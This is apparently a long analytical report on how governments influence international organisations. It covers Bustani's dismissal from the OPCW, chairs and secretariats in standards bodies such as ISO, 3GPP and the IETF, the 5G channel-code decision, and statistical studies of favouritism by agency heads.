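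Bustani replied in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) that the auditor had found nothing wrong with the accounts and that his critics had rejected an independent inquiry. He believed his real offence was treating all members equally. He had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had refused one member's demand for a copy of every inspection report. He also said his critics blamed him for encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the members had told him to seek universal membership.

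Iraq later became the best-known explanation for his removal. If Iraq had joined, it would have had to admit OPCW inspectors, and Bustani later argued that this would have weakened the American case for war. The timing fits, since he was removed less than a year before the invasion. But Mahley did not mention Iraq, and the dispute was older than the war plans. Mahley (2002), *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, says that the United States had given Bustani its views on the proper role of a Director-General as early as 1998. Iraq may have made the removal more urgent without being the only cause.

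Mahley also read from a document, dated 5 April and given only to the United States, which he presented as a secret offer from Bustani. It proposed appointing an American "freely chosen by the United States" as deputy head if Washington dropped its request for the conference. The next day, in his second *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani called Mahley's statement slanderous. If the offer was genuine, Bustani was willing to give up a senior post to keep his own job, even as he publicly defended the independence of the staff.

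### Two votes under different rules

The United States first tried the Executive Council. On 21 March, 17 members supported a motion calling on Bustani to resign, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The United States then asked for the special conference, which needed only two-thirds of the members present and voting. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002).

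The difference between the rules decided the outcome. Abstentions had the same effect as votes against the motion in the Council, but the conference did not count them. Under the conference's rule, the March motion would have passed with 17 of 22 votes. Only seven governments voted against dismissal in April, so 14 votes in favour would have been enough. The 48 governments that voted for dismissal were a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

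Britain, Germany, Japan and India voted with the United States to remove Bustani. Brazil, China, Russia, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus voted against, and France and most of the developing countries present abstained. The British government said that Bustani had lost the confidence of many Council members and that it was acting to keep the convention effective (Hansard (2002)). This reasoning is partly circular, because the American campaign had helped to destroy that confidence.

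Financial pressure played a part, though it is hard to say how large. The United States paid nearly a quarter of the OPCW's budget and threatened to cut off its funding, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Oust OPCW Director General* (2002). Bustani told the conference that the American contribution for 2002 was 12 million euros, half of which had already arrived, and asked whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap". After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed, according to the Arms Control Association. Members who worried about the organisation's finances therefore had a reason to let Bustani go, whatever they thought of the charges.

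### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that he was not an ordinary staff member and that the conference had made a political decision, which no tribunal could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons.

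The judges found that the conference had met lawfully but had given "extremely vague" reasons for the dismissal. They reasoned that if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked during a fixed term, officials would be exposed to political pressure and the organisation could not work properly. The judges accepted that members could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent body, and Bustani had been given no such procedure. They did not rule on his claim that the United States had threatened to withhold money.

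The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, less what he had already received, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, which Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held for a year by then. The United States had quickly welcomed Pfirter's appointment, according to Arms Control Today.

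The judgment protects a head's salary much better than the post itself. The OPCW paid the damages from a budget funded by all its members, so other governments bore most of the cost of a removal the United States had sought. The IAEA also accepts this tribunal's jurisdiction, and its Director General could probably win a similar case. But members can refuse a head another term without proving misconduct, so a government that wants a new head can wait for the current term to end.

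### Why pressure worked in The Hague and failed in Vienna

The Bush administration ran the campaigns against both Bustani and ElBaradei, and John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, pushed hard for both removals. Colin Powell's former chief of staff later accused Bolton of overstepping his bounds against ElBaradei, according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*. The United States paid about a quarter of each agency's budget, so its share cannot explain why the two campaigns had different results.

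The voting rules cannot explain the different outcomes either, because they made blocking ElBaradei look easier than removing Bustani. ElBaradei needed two-thirds of the 35 votes, so the United States needed only 12 against him. The biggest difference was what American allies wanted. Few European governments had a strong reason to defend Bustani in 2002. In 2005 Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and ElBaradei supported a negotiated solution. He had also been right about Iraq, which made American complaints about his judgement much less persuasive.

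There is no public evidence that either campaign changed a technical finding. ElBaradei did not withdraw his conclusions on Iraq, and he still left the judgement on Iran's compliance to the Board. The OPCW dispute concerned management and policy, not a particular inspection result, and Iraq did not join the convention until 2009, after a change of government. But a later head who has seen what happened to Bustani may soften a report's wording or choose a less sensitive site to inspect to avoid a quarrel, and an outsider would struggle to detect that.

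### Contributions, arrears and threats to leave

Treaties oblige members to pay assessed contributions, which fund the regular budget. Voluntary contributions pay for projects that the donor chooses, and a government can stop them without breaking any rule. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW normally lose their vote only when they owe about two years' contributions, so a large payer can hold back money for many months and still vote. The United States has long paid many agencies late in the year because of its own budget calendar, so late payment is not always a threat.

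Withholding assessed contributions is a blunt way to influence an agency's head, because it also stops work the payer wants. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the OPCW as facing financial and organisational problems in early 2002. The shortage of money had cut inspections in the countries the United States wanted inspected.

Voluntary contributions are easier to direct and can also serve as a reward. At their lunch in July 2009, the American diplomat told Amano that he expected US voluntary contributions to continue and that Washington would do everything possible to make his tenure a success. Japan was preparing its own gift to the agency to follow Amano's election. The Americans called the gift a "dowry", and Japanese diplomats were trying to release a first instalment of $2.4 million. Such payments are legal, but they make a Director General's early success depend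 on gifts from the governments that elected him.

A threat to leave has worked at the IAEA at least once. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld money. It returned early the next year after the agency confirmed that Israel could take part fully. The American demand was narrow, and the secretariat could meet it without changing its technical work.

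The United States had no such success at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It stopped paying its contributions in 2011, as American law required after the members admitted Palestine. The members did not reverse their decision, and in 2013 the United States lost its vote. UNESCO's head could not have reversed the decision, because it was the members who had made it.

### What the United States left and what it kept

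In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belonged to. In January 2026 he announced that the country would withdraw from 66 organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Renewable Energy Agency. The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO) that month, under an earlier order, and its latest withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December 2026.

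The IAEA, the ITU and the OPCW were not on the list. The administration said it preferred to spend its money on standard-setting bodies where it competes with China, including the ITU. It mostly left bodies whose purpose it rejected, and stayed in those that manage radio spectrum or inspect weapons programmes, where it would lose something practical by leaving.

China's foreign ministry responded to the January announcement by restating its commitment to the UN and to multilateralism. In May 2025 China had promised the WHO $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, about a sixth of what the United States gave annually in 2022 and 2023, so it does not replace the American contribution. China may not need to replace it to gain influence, because the remaining contributors gain influence when the largest one leaves, even if they pay no more than before.

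A government that carries out its threat to leave also gives up its part in choosing the next head. WHO members are due to elect a new Director-General in May 2027, and the United States will have no vote.

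## Does chairing a standards committee give a country control of the standard?

Unlike the head of the IAEA or the ITU, the chair of a standards committee has almost no staff and often works for a company with an interest in the result. A chair can speed up or delay the work and, in many committees, decides when the members have reached consensus. But a chair can't write a standard alone, and companies are usually free to ignore the finished text.

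### ISO and the IEC: national bodies vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for products such as shipping containers and bank cards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which is private, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which is part of the Chinese government.

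A new standard usually starts with a proposal from a national body. The members of the relevant committee vote on it, and enough of them must also promise to send experts (at least four members in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members). The experts then write a draft in a working group led by a convenor. Once the committee reaches consensus on the draft, national bodies vote on it in up to two rounds. In each round, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Ohde, who represents Japan on ISO's Technical Management Board, explains these thresholds in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (2026). The board consists of 15 national bodies and oversees the committees.

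Each committee also has a secretariat, provided by one national body rather than by international staff. That body organises the meetings, circulates the drafts and nominates the chair. The board appoints the chair and decides which country gets the secretariat. ANSI delegates most of its secretariats to American organisations that know the industry, according to its *US Secretariats*.

A chair must set aside any national position while presiding. The chair, with the secretariat's help, judges whether the committee has reached consensus and decides how to handle comments on a draft. Chairs normally serve for no more than nine years, though the board can make exceptions, as it did for the committee on sustainable cities in January 2025 (JSA's *TMB Resolutions 2025*).

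A chair cannot overrule a vote or supply missing experts. In June 2026 the board refused to relax the minimum number of countries that must promise experts for a proposed safety standard on die-casting machines. Only a minority of the four countries with leading manufacturers of these machines (China, Germany, Italy and Japan) had promised experts.

At the same meeting the board turned down a Chinese proposal for a new committee on industrial clusters and an Iranian one for a committee on construction management, and suggested giving both subjects to existing committees. Members had also objected to overlap in two other proposals, one from South Korea and one from Britain, France, Denmark, Brazil and India, but the board let those go to a vote of all ISO members. Overlap alone therefore does not explain the refusals. The two proposals that went to a vote did differ in other ways, since South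 Korea wanted to upgrade an existing subcommittee and ISO had been discussing the five-country proposal for more than a year. The board has also decided in China's favour, creating a committee on contact centres in February 2025 and giving China the secretariat, according to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association.

In February 2025 ISO's Council, its main governing body, approved a conflict-of-interest policy that also covers technical committees. In June 2026 the board approved guidance on how the policy applies to them. Participants must now be asked to declare their interests at the start of every committee meeting. Representing an employer or an industry is not in itself a conflict, since ISO expects its experts to do that.

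### Companies at 3GPP, individuals at the IETF

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the standards for mobile networks, including 5G. Companies take part through seven regional standards bodies and send engineers to represent them. 3GPP's working groups try to reach consensus and rarely vote on technical questions.

Each 3GPP working group elects its own chair every two years by secret ballot. Candidates need a letter of support from an employer, and if none of them wins 71 per cent of the votes, there is a second ballot. The chair and vice-chair should not come from the same region or group of companies. The chair decides when the group has reached consensus, writes the question if there is a vote, and can impose a temporary arrangement if the members remain divided. Members can appeal to a higher committee, and 30 per cent of them can demand a secret vote on dismissing the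 chair.

The IETF, the open engineering body that opposed New IP, has no formal members, and participants are supposed to give their own technical opinion, not their employer's. It avoids formal votes and works by "rough consensus", which means a working group can go ahead over some objections if the chair decides that the group has considered them properly.

IETF chairs have more personal discretion than chairs at ISO. They can accept or reject contributions, decide when a text becomes an official draft of the group, and rule first on disputes. But senior officials called area directors appoint and can replace them, and a steering group must approve a document before the IETF publishes it as a standard.

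### Chairs accused of bias

A committee's leaders can abuse their position by controlling how a standard is interpreted, even if they don't change its text. In a well-known case from 1971, an American maker of boiler controls, McDonnell & Miller, faced a new competitor called Hydrolevel. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chair of the boiler subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the subcommittee's chair helped to draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The society passed the question to the chair, who wrote a reply implying that the devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

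In 2011 the American company TruePosition accused Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent of using their employees' positions as chairs at 3GPP to keep its technology for locating phones out of the 4G standard. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether this was true. IETF participants have also accused chairs of favouring their employers' solutions. In the cases that Baron and Kanevskaia review in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, the IETF's appeal bodies found no conflict of interest.

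### Who becomes a chair

The best data on chairs come from Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021). They collected attendance lists and minutes from 3GPP for 1999 to early 2019 and from the IETF for 1994 to 2019. This gave them 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people, of whom 1,286 had served as a chair or vice-chair.

The researchers wanted to know whether people became chairs because of who they were or whom they worked for. They focused on 1,274 appointments to existing groups, because they could see who else had taken part and might have been a candidate. For each person they recorded past attendance, technical contributions, patents, country of residence and employer.

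Experience and expertise mattered most in choosing leaders at both organisations. Working for one of the largest participants also improved a person's chances at the IETF, but had no significant effect at 3GPP. The rules would suggest the opposite, because the IETF asks people to take part as individuals and 3GPP treats them as company representatives. One possible reason is that 3GPP openly balances companies and regions, while the IETF relies on volunteers, whose time large companies can more easily pay for.

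Their later chapter deals with China directly and adds data from the group that develops Wi-Fi at the engineering association IEEE. The Chinese share of attendees rose in all three organisations, though Westerners remained a clear majority. The Chinese share of chairs was well below that of attendees.

Huawei's position was much stronger than China's as a whole. In the most recent years it became the first company to send the most people to all three organisations. It was also over-represented among chairs, as large participants generally are. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm held many chairs at 3GPP, and Cisco held the most at the IETF. Huawei had hired far more people with previous standards experience than its rivals. Because experience is the best predictor of becoming a chair, Huawei could expect more chairs later.

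Baron's research centre has received money from Huawei's competitors Qualcomm and Intel, but these findings do not support the case against Huawei. A bigger limitation is that the study explains who becomes a chair, not whether chairs then help their employers. The data also end in 2019. *Harnessing Global Standards for Technological Leadership* (Li, Deng and Moffat, 2026) compares American, British and Chinese companies' membership of 19 standards bodies up to 2025. China's share at 3GPP rose from almost nothing in 2000 to about 35 per cent by the mid-2020s, so the number of experienced Chinese candidates has probably grown too.

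### Counting secretariats

The widely quoted figure of 88 Chinese committee secretariats at ISO and the IEC in 2019 looks too high. It comes from a Chinese government report, according to SESEC's *China in International Standardization*. China had only 75 at the end of 2020, so the figure implies a loss of 13. ISO counted 66 Chinese secretariats in 2020, which leaves nine at the IEC, where China had only 11 a year later. A total of 88 in 2019 would have required a sudden rise and fall at one of the two organisations, so the Chinese report probably used a broader definition.

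The latest full counts are from the end of 2023 for ISO (ISO 2024) and from May 2024 for the IEC (Barrett 2024, *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*).

| Country | ISO secretariats | IEC secretariats | Both | ISO working-group convenors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 133 | 38 | 171 | 367 |
| United States | 93 | 27 | 120 | 416 |
| Japan | 81 | 24 | 105 | 228 |
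| France | 82 | 22 | 104 | 220 |
| China | 81 | 15 | 96 | 292 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 19 | 94 | 229 |

China's total rose from 75 to 96 in a little over three years, while the United States fell from 103 to 93 at ISO alone. China is stronger among the convenors, who work more closely with the drafters. Its combined number of ISO secretariats and convenors rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, about 11 per cent of the total. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent.

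In these counts, a secretariat for steel wire ropes carries as much weight as one for AI. The counts also hide the difference between running a secretariat and holding the chair. In November 2021, Germany ran 36 IEC secretariats but held 57 chairs, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*, so Germans must have chaired many committees whose secretariats other countries ran.

An expert's nationality can also mislead about whose interests they serve. Barrett points out that an American multinational could pay for experts from its offices in several countries, each representing a different national body.

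A country can shape a standard without holding the chair if it brings a draft and the people to work on it. China seems to get more from proposing standards than its share of posts would suggest. *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) reports figures from China's market regulator that Chinese experts led the work on 285 ISO and IEC standards published in 2025, and that China submitted 505 new proposals. ISO and the IEC together published almost 1,900 standards in 2023. If they published about as many in 2025, China led about 15 per cent of them, compared with its 11 per cent of ISO posts and 8 per cent of IEC secretariats.

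### How 3GPP chose the codes for 5G

In 2016 a 3GPP working group had to choose the channel codes for 5G. A channel code adds bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Every 5G phone and base station would have to use the chosen codes, so companies with patents on them could expect royalties.

The group considered three main families:

- Turbo codes, which 3G and 4G networks already used. The French operator Orange was among their supporters.
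- Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager invented around 1960. The receiver runs many small checks, each on a few bits, and repeats them until the errors disappear. It can do much of this in parallel, which suits very fast connections. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel backed them.
- Polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published in 2009. They combine repeated uses of a noisy channel so that some positions in the message become almost free of errors and others almost useless. The sender puts the data in the good positions. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes and was their main supporter.

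All three can come close to the theoretical limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry, so the companies argued over smaller differences in performance, the cost and maturity of the chips, and, less openly, patents.

In Lisbon in October 2016, the group chose LDPC for long blocks of user data. Huawei and its allies still hoped to get polar codes accepted for short blocks. In Reno, Nevada, that November, the group agreed on a package that used LDPC for all user data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit.

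Qualcomm's side won the larger share because its code carries user data, which makes up most of the traffic. Huawei got its preferred technology, polar codes, into every 5G phone, and Chinese media celebrated this as a national success. Patent royalties are hard to divide between the two codes because companies license their patents as a portfolio. In 2021 Huawei said it would charge no more than $2.50 per phone for all its 5G patents, only some of which concern polar codes.

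Neither Huawei nor Qualcomm chaired the group, so holding the chair does not explain this result. The chair, Satoshi Nagata of the Japanese operator NTT Docomo, could keep the meeting going and test possible compromises. Neither camp could get everything it wanted past the other. Huawei's strong position came from its patents, its research and the companies it brought with it.

Chinese companies did not always act as a bloc. Lenovo, which had LDPC patents, supported LDPC in Lisbon and then polar codes in Reno. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused it of betraying Huawei. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company, and Huawei issued a statement thanking Lenovo for its support in Reno. The episode still gave other Chinese companies good reason to keep quiet about technical disagreements.

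### AI standards

ISO and the IEC develop their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. It belongs to JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. ANSI runs the secretariats of SC 42 and JTC 1.

SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, was an engineer based in the United States who worked for Huawei when he took the post. The committee would therefore have counted as Chinese by its chair's employer then, although it counts as American by its secretariat. Diab was still chair in 2025, and the nine-year limit would normally end his tenure around the end of 2026.

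The United States will also keep the chair of JTC 1. Laura Lindsay of Microsoft takes over in 2027 for three years, according to ANSI (2025). JTC 1 chose her at its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, where China also persuaded the committee to set up a study group, led by a Chinese convenor, on neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain (SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*). The group cannot issue a standard, but it gives China an early part in deciding what a future standard might cover.

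One of the main disputes over SC 42's work has concerned the choice between international and European standards, not rivalry between the United States and China. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organisations should manage their use of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Many companies wanted Europe to adopt the international text, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard and opened it for comments in October 2025.

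Americans could not have used SC 42's secretariat to prevent this, because the decision belonged to European institutions. SC 42 can still influence companies outside Europe, and the European drafters have reused some of its other work.

### How alarmed should other countries be?

American officials have treated Chinese chairs as a security risk. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told the Senate in 2019 that officials from Huawei and China Mobile could steer the ITU and 3GPP towards standards that favoured their own companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021) said that China rewarded companies for proposing standards and coerced Chinese firms into voting as a bloc. Pollock and Taylor wrote that China was taking leadership posts to dominate emerging technologies.

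Some of this is well founded. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. Chinese subsidies for proposals have also filled some committees with weak papers.

But such cases appear to be rare. In 2021 the US government asked industry whether China was manipulating international standards. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) examined replies from 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise admit that companies that sell to China may have been afraid to complain, but they heard much the same from American standards experts in private.

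Sheehan and Feldgoise also argue that for a manipulated standard to take effect, other experts would have to accept it and companies would then have to use it. The industry could ignore a bad standard. This argument is good where many competitors take part and buyers have a choice, but weaker where a government makes a standard compulsory or where few rivals attend, as happened with the ITU's work on facial recognition.

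ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration’s Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) also attributes influence over standards mainly to companies and their experts. That fits the 5G decision, and it implies that a government worried about China should help its own engineers attend meetings rather than compete for chairmanships.

Barrett, writing for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, asked whether China held more posts than its technology would justify. He compared each country's posts at ISO and the IEC with its patents and scientific papers. China had fewer posts than either measure would predict, and Germany and several other European countries had more. He concluded that capture was not yet apparent but could become a risk. Chinese subsidies have probably inflated the country's patent count, so its shortfall in posts may be smaller than it looks. The comparison does not cover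 what the people in these posts did.

The ITU's standards sector is the clearest exception. Chinese companies supplied 4 per cent of its written contributions in 2002 and 55 per cent in 2021, according to a study cited by Barrett. Huawei employees have chaired its study group on multimedia and some of its temporary groups on AI.

The rules for ITU chairs favour a wide spread of countries. Governments and companies nominate candidates, and the assembly of member states appoints them for at most two terms. If candidates are equally qualified, the assembly prefers those from members that hold fewer chairs. But the rules cannot make Western companies attend, and many prefer to work in 3GPP or the IETF. That leaves Chinese companies with less opposition at the ITU, but it also makes ITU standards less important in Western markets. Even with less opposition, the New IP proposal failed at the ITU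 once enough opponents attended.

### How American restrictions disrupted the committees

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American technology to listed firms without a licence. Standards committees exist to share technology, and nobody was sure how far the ban applied to them.

IEEE, which is based in the United States, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days. Chairs at 3GPP briefly had to open each meeting with a statement on complying with the American rules, but Baron and Kanevskaia report that 3GPP also backed down after its members objected. They argue that excluding companies breaks the principle that standards work is open to all, and that other countries could see it as the kind of government interference that Washington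 accuses China of. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European experts thought excluding China completely would probably destroy the international system.

The ban also hurt the companies it was meant to help. Some American engineers stopped discussing technical details in meetings that Huawei attended, because their lawyers feared that this would count as an illegal export, while Huawei's engineers could keep making proposals. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other companies on the list.

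## Do international officials favour their home countries? What the statistical studies find

Baron and Kanevskaia could explain who becomes the chair of a standards committee, but not whether chairs then help their employers. Political scientists similarly have good data on which countries get international posts, but much less on what those countries gain from them. Studies of many officials are still useful because a famous case, such as Bustani's dismissal, may not be typical. However, most of these studies are about jobs and money, and very few are about technical decisions.

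### Which countries get the senior posts

UN yearbooks list the holders of about 80 of the most senior posts in the Secretariat. From 1947 to 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the most of these posts relative to their populations. The United States was also overrepresented relative to its population, and China was heavily underrepresented.

A country's population is only a rough guide to how many senior UN posts it should hold, because the UN must put competence and integrity first. But large differences in representation remain after allowing for countries' corruption levels and numbers of university graduates. A country's investment in diplomacy is the most reliable predictor of senior posts. Democracy, wealth, military spending and foreign aid also predict them, but less strongly. These are correlations, so a country with a large diplomatic service may be lobbying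 better or may just produce more people with the right experience.

The distribution of senior posts changes slowly. Western Europe and its "offshoots", such as the United States and Australia, fell from 18 to 13 per cent of the world's population between 1965 and 2005, but their share of the posts rose from 41 to 45 per cent. Within that group, Americans lost posts and nationals of old US allies gained them. Those allies increasingly voted differently from the United States in the General Assembly, especially from the 1980s, so their nationals became a weaker substitute for Americans.

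Parizek and Stephen (2021), in *The long march through the institutions*, tracked Brazilian, Russian, Indian and Chinese staff in the secretariats of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the UN system over two decades. Some posts moved from established to emerging powers, but China's results were mixed and Russia did poorly. Parizek and Stephen conclude that staffing is only loosely related to shifts in economic size. One likely reason is that an economy can double in a decade, while an agency replaces its staff a few at a time. The staffing figures don't show who makes the decisions in a secretariat.

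Some countries also keep particular posts. Under a General Assembly rule, nobody should normally succeed a compatriot in a senior post, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. Yet Americans have always run UNICEF, the UN children's fund, and six Britons in a row have coordinated the UN's emergency relief, as Global Observatory's *UN80* (2025) reports.

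*Staffing the United Nations* (2021), by Courtney Fung and Shing-hon Lam, found that China held few senior posts for a country of its importance. Among the permanent members of the Security Council and the countries that hope to join them, only Russia held fewer executive posts. No Chinese national had led an agency dealing with international security. Chinese staff numbers grew faster in agencies with a Chinese head, but from a low base.

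### Do heads bring in their compatriots?

Data on 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, including the IAEA and the ITU, suggest that staffing favours the leader's home country under leaders of many nationalities. When a country's national was head or deputy head of an agency, the number of professional staff from that country grew about four percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. A country with 100 professionals at the agency would have about 20 extra after five years. The number of support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not change significantly.

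Voluntary contributions explain part of the increase. Governments gave an agency more when one of their nationals was near the top, and countries that gave more also gained more staff. Countries that voted with the leader's country in the General Assembly gained staff too. Since 2010 the effect has been stronger for developing countries than for rich ones.

None of this proves that heads rejected better candidates. Having a head from a country may make the agency better known there, so that more good people apply. The data also do not separate senior posts from junior ones, so 20 extra staff could give a country much influence or very little.

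### Did the post cause the gain?

States that win posts may already be rising in influence. China's economy, UN contributions and diplomatic service all grew in the years when its nationals came to head four UN agencies. A researcher who simply compared countries whose nationals head agencies with countries whose nationals do not would therefore attribute to the agency heads gains that China might have made anyway.

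The estimate for the 25 agencies deals with part of this problem by comparing each country with itself:

staff growth = β × (national in a top post the year before) + country's characteristics + fixed effect for each country and agency + fixed effect for each year

The number β is the effect of the post, here about 0.04. The fixed effect for each country and agency removes lasting advantages, such as having been a founding member, and the fixed effect for each year removes changes that affected everybody, such as a hiring freeze across the UN. β therefore measures how one country's staff changes when it gains or loses a top post, compared with changes elsewhere.

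Something else might still have changed in that country at the same time. Researchers therefore check whether its staff numbers were already growing unusually fast before its national took over, and in this case they were not. The check is good at detecting a slow rise in influence, but less good at detecting a recruitment drive that a government starts in the same year as its campaign for the top post.

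Rotating offices provide better evidence, because a state gets one when its turn comes. *Strategies of a Rising Power* (Chen 2025) studied the yearly chairs of the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It found that countries received seven times more in commitments from Chinese government agencies in the years when they held the chair. ASEAN's chair normally passes in alphabetical order, so a country's growing influence can't explain why it holds the chair. The African Union's chair is less random, because although it rotates between regions, governments choose the country within the region.

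Chen found no such pattern for Chinese banks or for countries with temporary seats on the UN Security Council. This suggests that Beijing was deliberately courting regional leaders, but it is not evidence that they gave Beijing anything in return.

The effect of nationality is particularly hard to isolate at the World Bank and the IMF. Clark studied the officials who represent them in negotiations with member states and found that both institutions tend to send officials with "privileged" characteristics, including nationality, to economically powerful countries. If those countries get better terms, the reason might be their economic power rather than the official who handled their case.

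### When the post comes with money

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Each member state nominates a commissioner, who must then act for the EU as a whole. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the commissioners for agriculture, who controlled a fund that took the largest share of the EU budget. A country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year, while its national held the post.

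They found no unusual rise before the commissioner took office, and calculated that an unmeasured cause would have to be implausibly strong to explain the result. The main weakness is that only a handful of countries held the post in the years they studied. The budget figures also don't show whether the commissioner asked for the money or staff guessed what would please him.

Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker (2010) found that developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's executive board received about twice as much lending from the bank's main lending arm as those without one, but found no significant difference in lending from its fund for the poorest countries. Board members represent governments, so this is evidence about a governing body, not a secretariat.

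A head's home country may also want the agency to help other countries. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent, and UN aid by 8 per cent, when the country joined the Council. The changes in aid closely matched the dates when countries joined and left, which makes a coincidence unlikely. UNICEF seems to have accounted for the UN increase. It had an American head but also depended heavily on American money, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

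### What China's heads did not change

China's partners did not gain in this way when Chinese nationals led UN agencies. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, collected data on 12,481 projects by 11 UN agencies from 1988 to 2022. Chinese nationals had led four of the agencies: the ITU, the FAO, the civil aviation agency ICAO and the industrial development agency UNIDO.

The study found that countries that voted like China at the UN did not receive more projects under a Chinese head, and that countries close to the United States did not receive fewer, either during the head's time in office or afterwards. Defining China's partners by trade and investment ties instead of votes gave the same result. But the data cover only four Chinese heads, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The findings also concern China's partners rather than China itself, so they don't directly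 contradict the EU result. The head of a UN agency also has less control over where money goes than the agriculture commissioner had.

China's reputation did seem to improve. In a separate experiment by Arias and Hulvey, about 530 people in Brazil and about 530 in France read about a UN body with a Chinese, American or Swiss head. French readers' trust in China was about six percentage points higher when the head was Chinese. But compared with a Swiss head, a Chinese head lowered the UN's perceived legitimacy by about nine points, and an American head lowered it by about five.

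### Whose outlook do officials adopt?

Staff might also change their decisions to suit a new head without being told to. To test this, Arias and Hulvey recruited 200 people who had worked for international organisations. They told each of them that the agency's head was Chinese, American or Swiss, then asked them to choose between pairs of invented aid projects. Their choices did not differ significantly with the head's nationality, or with a hint that the head favoured working with a Chinese-led bank or with the World Bank. The priority the agency had given the project mattered most.

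Random assignment rules out the explanation that rising states simply attract sympathetic staff. But the participants were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, and their choices could not affect their careers. An official whose contract is about to expire might try harder to please the real head of their organisation.

Officials may be independent of their organisation's head and still see the world as people at home do. For *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior European Commission officials in the 1990s and again in 2002. Support for giving European institutions authority over national ones was fairly high, but the officials' views owed more to earlier experience than to working at the Commission. That experience included work in a national ministry, loyalty to a party at home, and the way their own country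 divided power. So an organisation may have a common outlook partly because of whom it recruits.

Officials' own statements conflict, and both men quoted here had reasons to say what their audiences wanted to hear. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese former UN under-secretary-general, said on Chinese television in 2018 that Chinese international civil servants would "undoubtedly defend" their country's interests where its sovereignty and security were concerned. Qu Dongyu, the Chinese head of the FAO, has rejected the idea that he is a political figure.

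The wording of official reports is a better guide to favouritism than interviews are. *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations* (Lam and Fung, 2021) compared the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese government documents. Bodies whose leaders came from China, or from countries that voted like China, used more terms of Chinese origin, such as "Belt and Road Initiative". They also tended to use common words such as "cooperation" in Beijing's sense.

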